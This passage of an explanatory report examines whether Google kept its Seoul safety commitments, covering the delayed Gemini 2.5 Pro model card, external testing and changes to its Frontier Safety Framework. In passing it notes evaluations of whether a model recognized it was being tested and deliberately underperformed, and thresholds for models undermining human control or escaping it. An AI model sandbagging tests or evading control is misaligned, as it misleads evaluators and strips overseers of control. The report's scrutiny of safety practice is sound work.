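The Midas Project mainly judges whether a policy has the required parts, while SaferAI scores how complete and firm those parts are. A company can fulfil the promise by covering every required subject but still lose marks with SaferAI for tentative wording, such as Google's "may involve" a pause.

However, a firm written commitment doesn't guarantee good conduct. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to publish risk information and Google only 25%, because Google had listed the capabilities it tracks without promising to report the results. Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results, while Google had published dangerous-capability results in 2024 without any such commitment. Google may well have disclosed more than xAI, even though its disclosure policy was weaker.

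SaferAI's score doesn't show whether a policy would work, either, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies describe the right processes, not whether those processes are well designed. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it.

Companies' compliance with their own frameworks is the hardest thing to grade from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such assessments are scarce because most frameworks are new, public information is lacking and there are no standard external audits. Without an audit, an outsider has to look for occasions when a company's promise and its conduct are both public, such as a major model release.

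## Did Google keep its promises on transparency and external evaluation afterwards?

The tracker drew little public response. ITU cited the tracker's totals in the 2025 governance report as an example of "uneven corporate engagement" with the Seoul commitments. Google doesn't appear to have responded to the tracker. Johnston had planned to keep the report card up to date, but there is no sign that the Midas Project changed Google's entry.

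A much larger argument began six weeks after the tracker's launch, when Google released a new model without a model card.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

TIME magazine and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the activist group that led the campaign against Google, agree on the main dates:

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and advertised it as beating rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests. Within days it had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
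- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch.
- 9 April: Fortune (2025) reported on the missing card. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model before release, but didn't answer direct questions about whether UK AISI had taken part.
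- 16 April: Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release. It had a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers.
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

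A longer report seems to have followed in late June. By then PauseAI was advertising a 30 June protest on a web page titled *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and complaining that none of Google's reports had named the testers or disclosed whether any government was involved.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. In an open letter organized by PauseAI's British branch, they called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and government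 agencies involved, with the dates of their tests.

Google finally supplied some of the missing information when a spokesperson told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI got the model only after its release on 25 March. That was a step back from 2024, when Google had given the institute access to a Gemini model before release.

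Google also told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said that its models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This is accurate, but most readers would wrongly assume that the institute's checks came before the release.

### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

The best-known complaint, that the model card was late, has weak support in the wording of the commitments. Neither the best practice on public reporting nor commitment VII, on transparency, sets a date, and Google did eventually report. TIME wrote that the signatories had promised to "publicly report" risk assessments as well as capabilities, but in AGORA's copy of the text, only commitment VII covers public reporting of risk assessments.

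The complaint is much stronger when judged against the spirit of the text. People who hear a company promise to report on its models will naturally expect the reports in time to be useful, but anyone deciding in early April whether to rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety results to go on. Some delay can be reasonable, since a report due on release day could push staff to rush their tests. But if Google wanted an extra month, it could have said so in advance, and it had set itself no deadline.

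PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of commitment I, on risk assessment. It argued that the first safety report came late and didn't mention external testing. This complaint fits commitment VII better, because commitment I requires companies to assess risks and doesn't deal with publication. Google said it had tested the model before release, and nobody has produced evidence that it hadn't.

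In August, Google disclosed when UK AISI got access to the model, which gave a better argument that Google had broken commitment I. Tests that begin after a release can't inform the decision to release. They can still lead to fixes, but by then the public is already using the model. Google has a good answer based on the commitments' wording, though. Companies promised to consider external results "as appropriate", and nothing in the commitments obliges an American company to give a British institute early access. TIME also didn't make clear when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis did their tests. It's possible that no outsider tested the model before the public had it, but this isn't established.

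The strongest charge concerns commitment VIII, under which companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. PauseAI said Google explicitly violated this commitment by staying silent about government testing, even when reporters asked. Google could reply that the commitment covers its general "process" for assessing risk, which it can describe once for all its models, and that its framework already mentioned external evaluators. But the framework said only that Google "may" use them, and a reference to unnamed "third-party external testers" shows that outsiders took part but not how. Google seems to have fallen short of the plain meaning of commitment VIII from April until late August, when it partly made up for this by answering a journalist's questions.

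Much of Google's defence depended on calling the March release "experimental". If it wasn't a deployment, the duty to assess risks before deployment didn't yet apply. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, so this argument isn't absurd. Doshi described such releases as limited rollouts to collect feedback before a production launch. But a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense, and the parliamentarians wrote that the label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Google DeepMind has since adopted a definition that supports the parliamentarians' view. In the current version of its framework, it counts any release to people outside Google as an external deployment and treats only small, private releases to particular groups as low-risk.

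Google also couldn't argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was outside the scope of the commitments, because it had advertised the model as its most capable yet. OpenAI made that argument about GPT-4.1 when it declined to publish a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

#### Did other companies do worse?

Some other AI companies were also slow to publish safety reports or published brief ones. When the letter came out, xAI still hadn't published a safety report for Grok 4. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. Nolan reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's.

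These comparisons are relevant to whether it was fair to single Google out, but they don't show that Google kept its word. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, said the group chose Google DeepMind because the company has its headquarters in London, and that the group was concerned about other companies too.

A comparison with OpenAI on external testing can also count against Google. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI listed the subjects each had tested, such as cyber and biological capabilities, and disclosed that the longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. So a company can disclose these details without publishing anything obviously dangerous or commercially sensitive.

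Critics also accused Google of breaking a separate promise it made to the White House in 2023. According to Fortune, companies pledged then to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The Seoul text is less specific about which releases need a report, so the White House promise may be the better basis for a complaint about the missing model card.

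### Outside testing since the dispute

Google has since been more open about who tests its models. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI in December 2025, it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing models including Gemini 3. It had kept these names out of its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro for months.

Google DeepMind's agreement with South Korea is less relevant to testing. *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) presents the company's work with the Korean AI Safety Institute as following from the Seoul commitments. But the company promised only to collaborate "on research and best practices", and didn't mention giving the institute models to test. Most of the announcement is about scientific research and training.

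In August 2026 Google DeepMind also began piloting what it called double-blind evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented the pilot as a way to build trust in benchmarks for proprietary models by running them in cryptographically secure environments. This could make external evaluation easier, because a company may not want to hand over its model and a tester may not want to hand over questions that the company could then train on.

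The clearest change is in how Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. On 30 September 2026, Google gave the model to a limited group first and withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Doshi's 2025 defence, that a small rollout can come before the safety report, fits this release far better than it fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro.

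Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with the 17 pages Google added to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Length alone proves little, but this report has separate sections on independent external testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which could make any test result misleading. Google also released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in stages, starting with cyber defenders, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

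As in 2024, Google's practice here is better than its written promises. Under the current framework, it still brings in external experts only "as needed" and doesn't promise to publish its results. A staff member at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, made the same complaint in a mostly favourable review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, noting that Google doesn't specify when outsiders would take part, what role they would have or what information they would get. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

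### What changed in the framework

Google has revised the framework twice since the tracker graded it. It published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, about three weeks after the parliamentarians' letter, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

In version 3.0, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also wrote that it conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. In version 3.1, it raised its recommended security for the misuse thresholds to RAND level 2 "plus", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. This partly fixes version 2.0's weakness against better-equipped thieves.

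Version 3.1 also has a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. The GovAI reviewer welcomed these because they start assessment and mitigation earlier. Surprisingly, though, the lower tier includes Google's threshold for a model that might significantly undermine human control.

Some thresholds have become harder to check. Google replaced the cyber threshold based on a tenfold cut in costs with one that requires a model to provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It also removed the example of doubling the rate of AI progress. Google had described its September 2025 definitions as "sharpened", and they may help its own staff focus on the worst threats. But the Midas Project's complaint about vague thresholds applies more to the current cyber threshold than to the one it graded.

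Google has roughly kept to the Seoul rule that companies explain such changes publicly. The GovAI reviewer pointed out that Google didn't issue a press release for version 3.1, but the company included a list of changes, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a passage about the new tier to its September announcement.

#### The clause about other companies

Version 3.1 no longer contains the most controversial sentence of version 2.0, in which Google said its adoption of the whole framework might depend on other companies. Google DeepMind has kept the reasoning behind that sentence, however, and still writes that some mitigations, including its recommended security levels, achieve little unless the whole field adopts them.

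Google has also built comparisons with competitors into its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a new Gemini model reaches the CBRN threshold but another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may count this in favour of release, on the grounds that its own model would add little extra risk. It may also judge its security adequate if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

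This is narrower than the old clause, which also covered testing and disclosure. Google sensibly doesn't list rivals' models as a factor when it decides whether to deploy a model that could accelerate AI research or escape control.

For misuse, the reasoning is sound for a single release but could fail if the whole industry adopts it. If every company treats its competitors' weak safeguards as a reason to accept a little more risk, the total risk can keep growing even though each increase looks small. Commitment IV makes no exception for risks others have already created. Google's best reply is that the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", which could include the models already available.

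#### The promise to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Google and other leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Google to reverse the change and said it was unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives.

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check the finding about Google against the successive versions of its framework. Google had already softened "would" to "may" between the first version and version 2.0, and in version 3.1 it no longer mentions a pause when describing response plans.

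Google still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before a model that has reached a threshold goes to outside users. But it requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release, "not internal deployment or further development". It can keep developing a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it considers the security of the weights adequate, or decides that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. In Seoul, it had promised not to develop the model at all in the extreme case.

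Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, though, he and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have all said they would support one only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone can verify.
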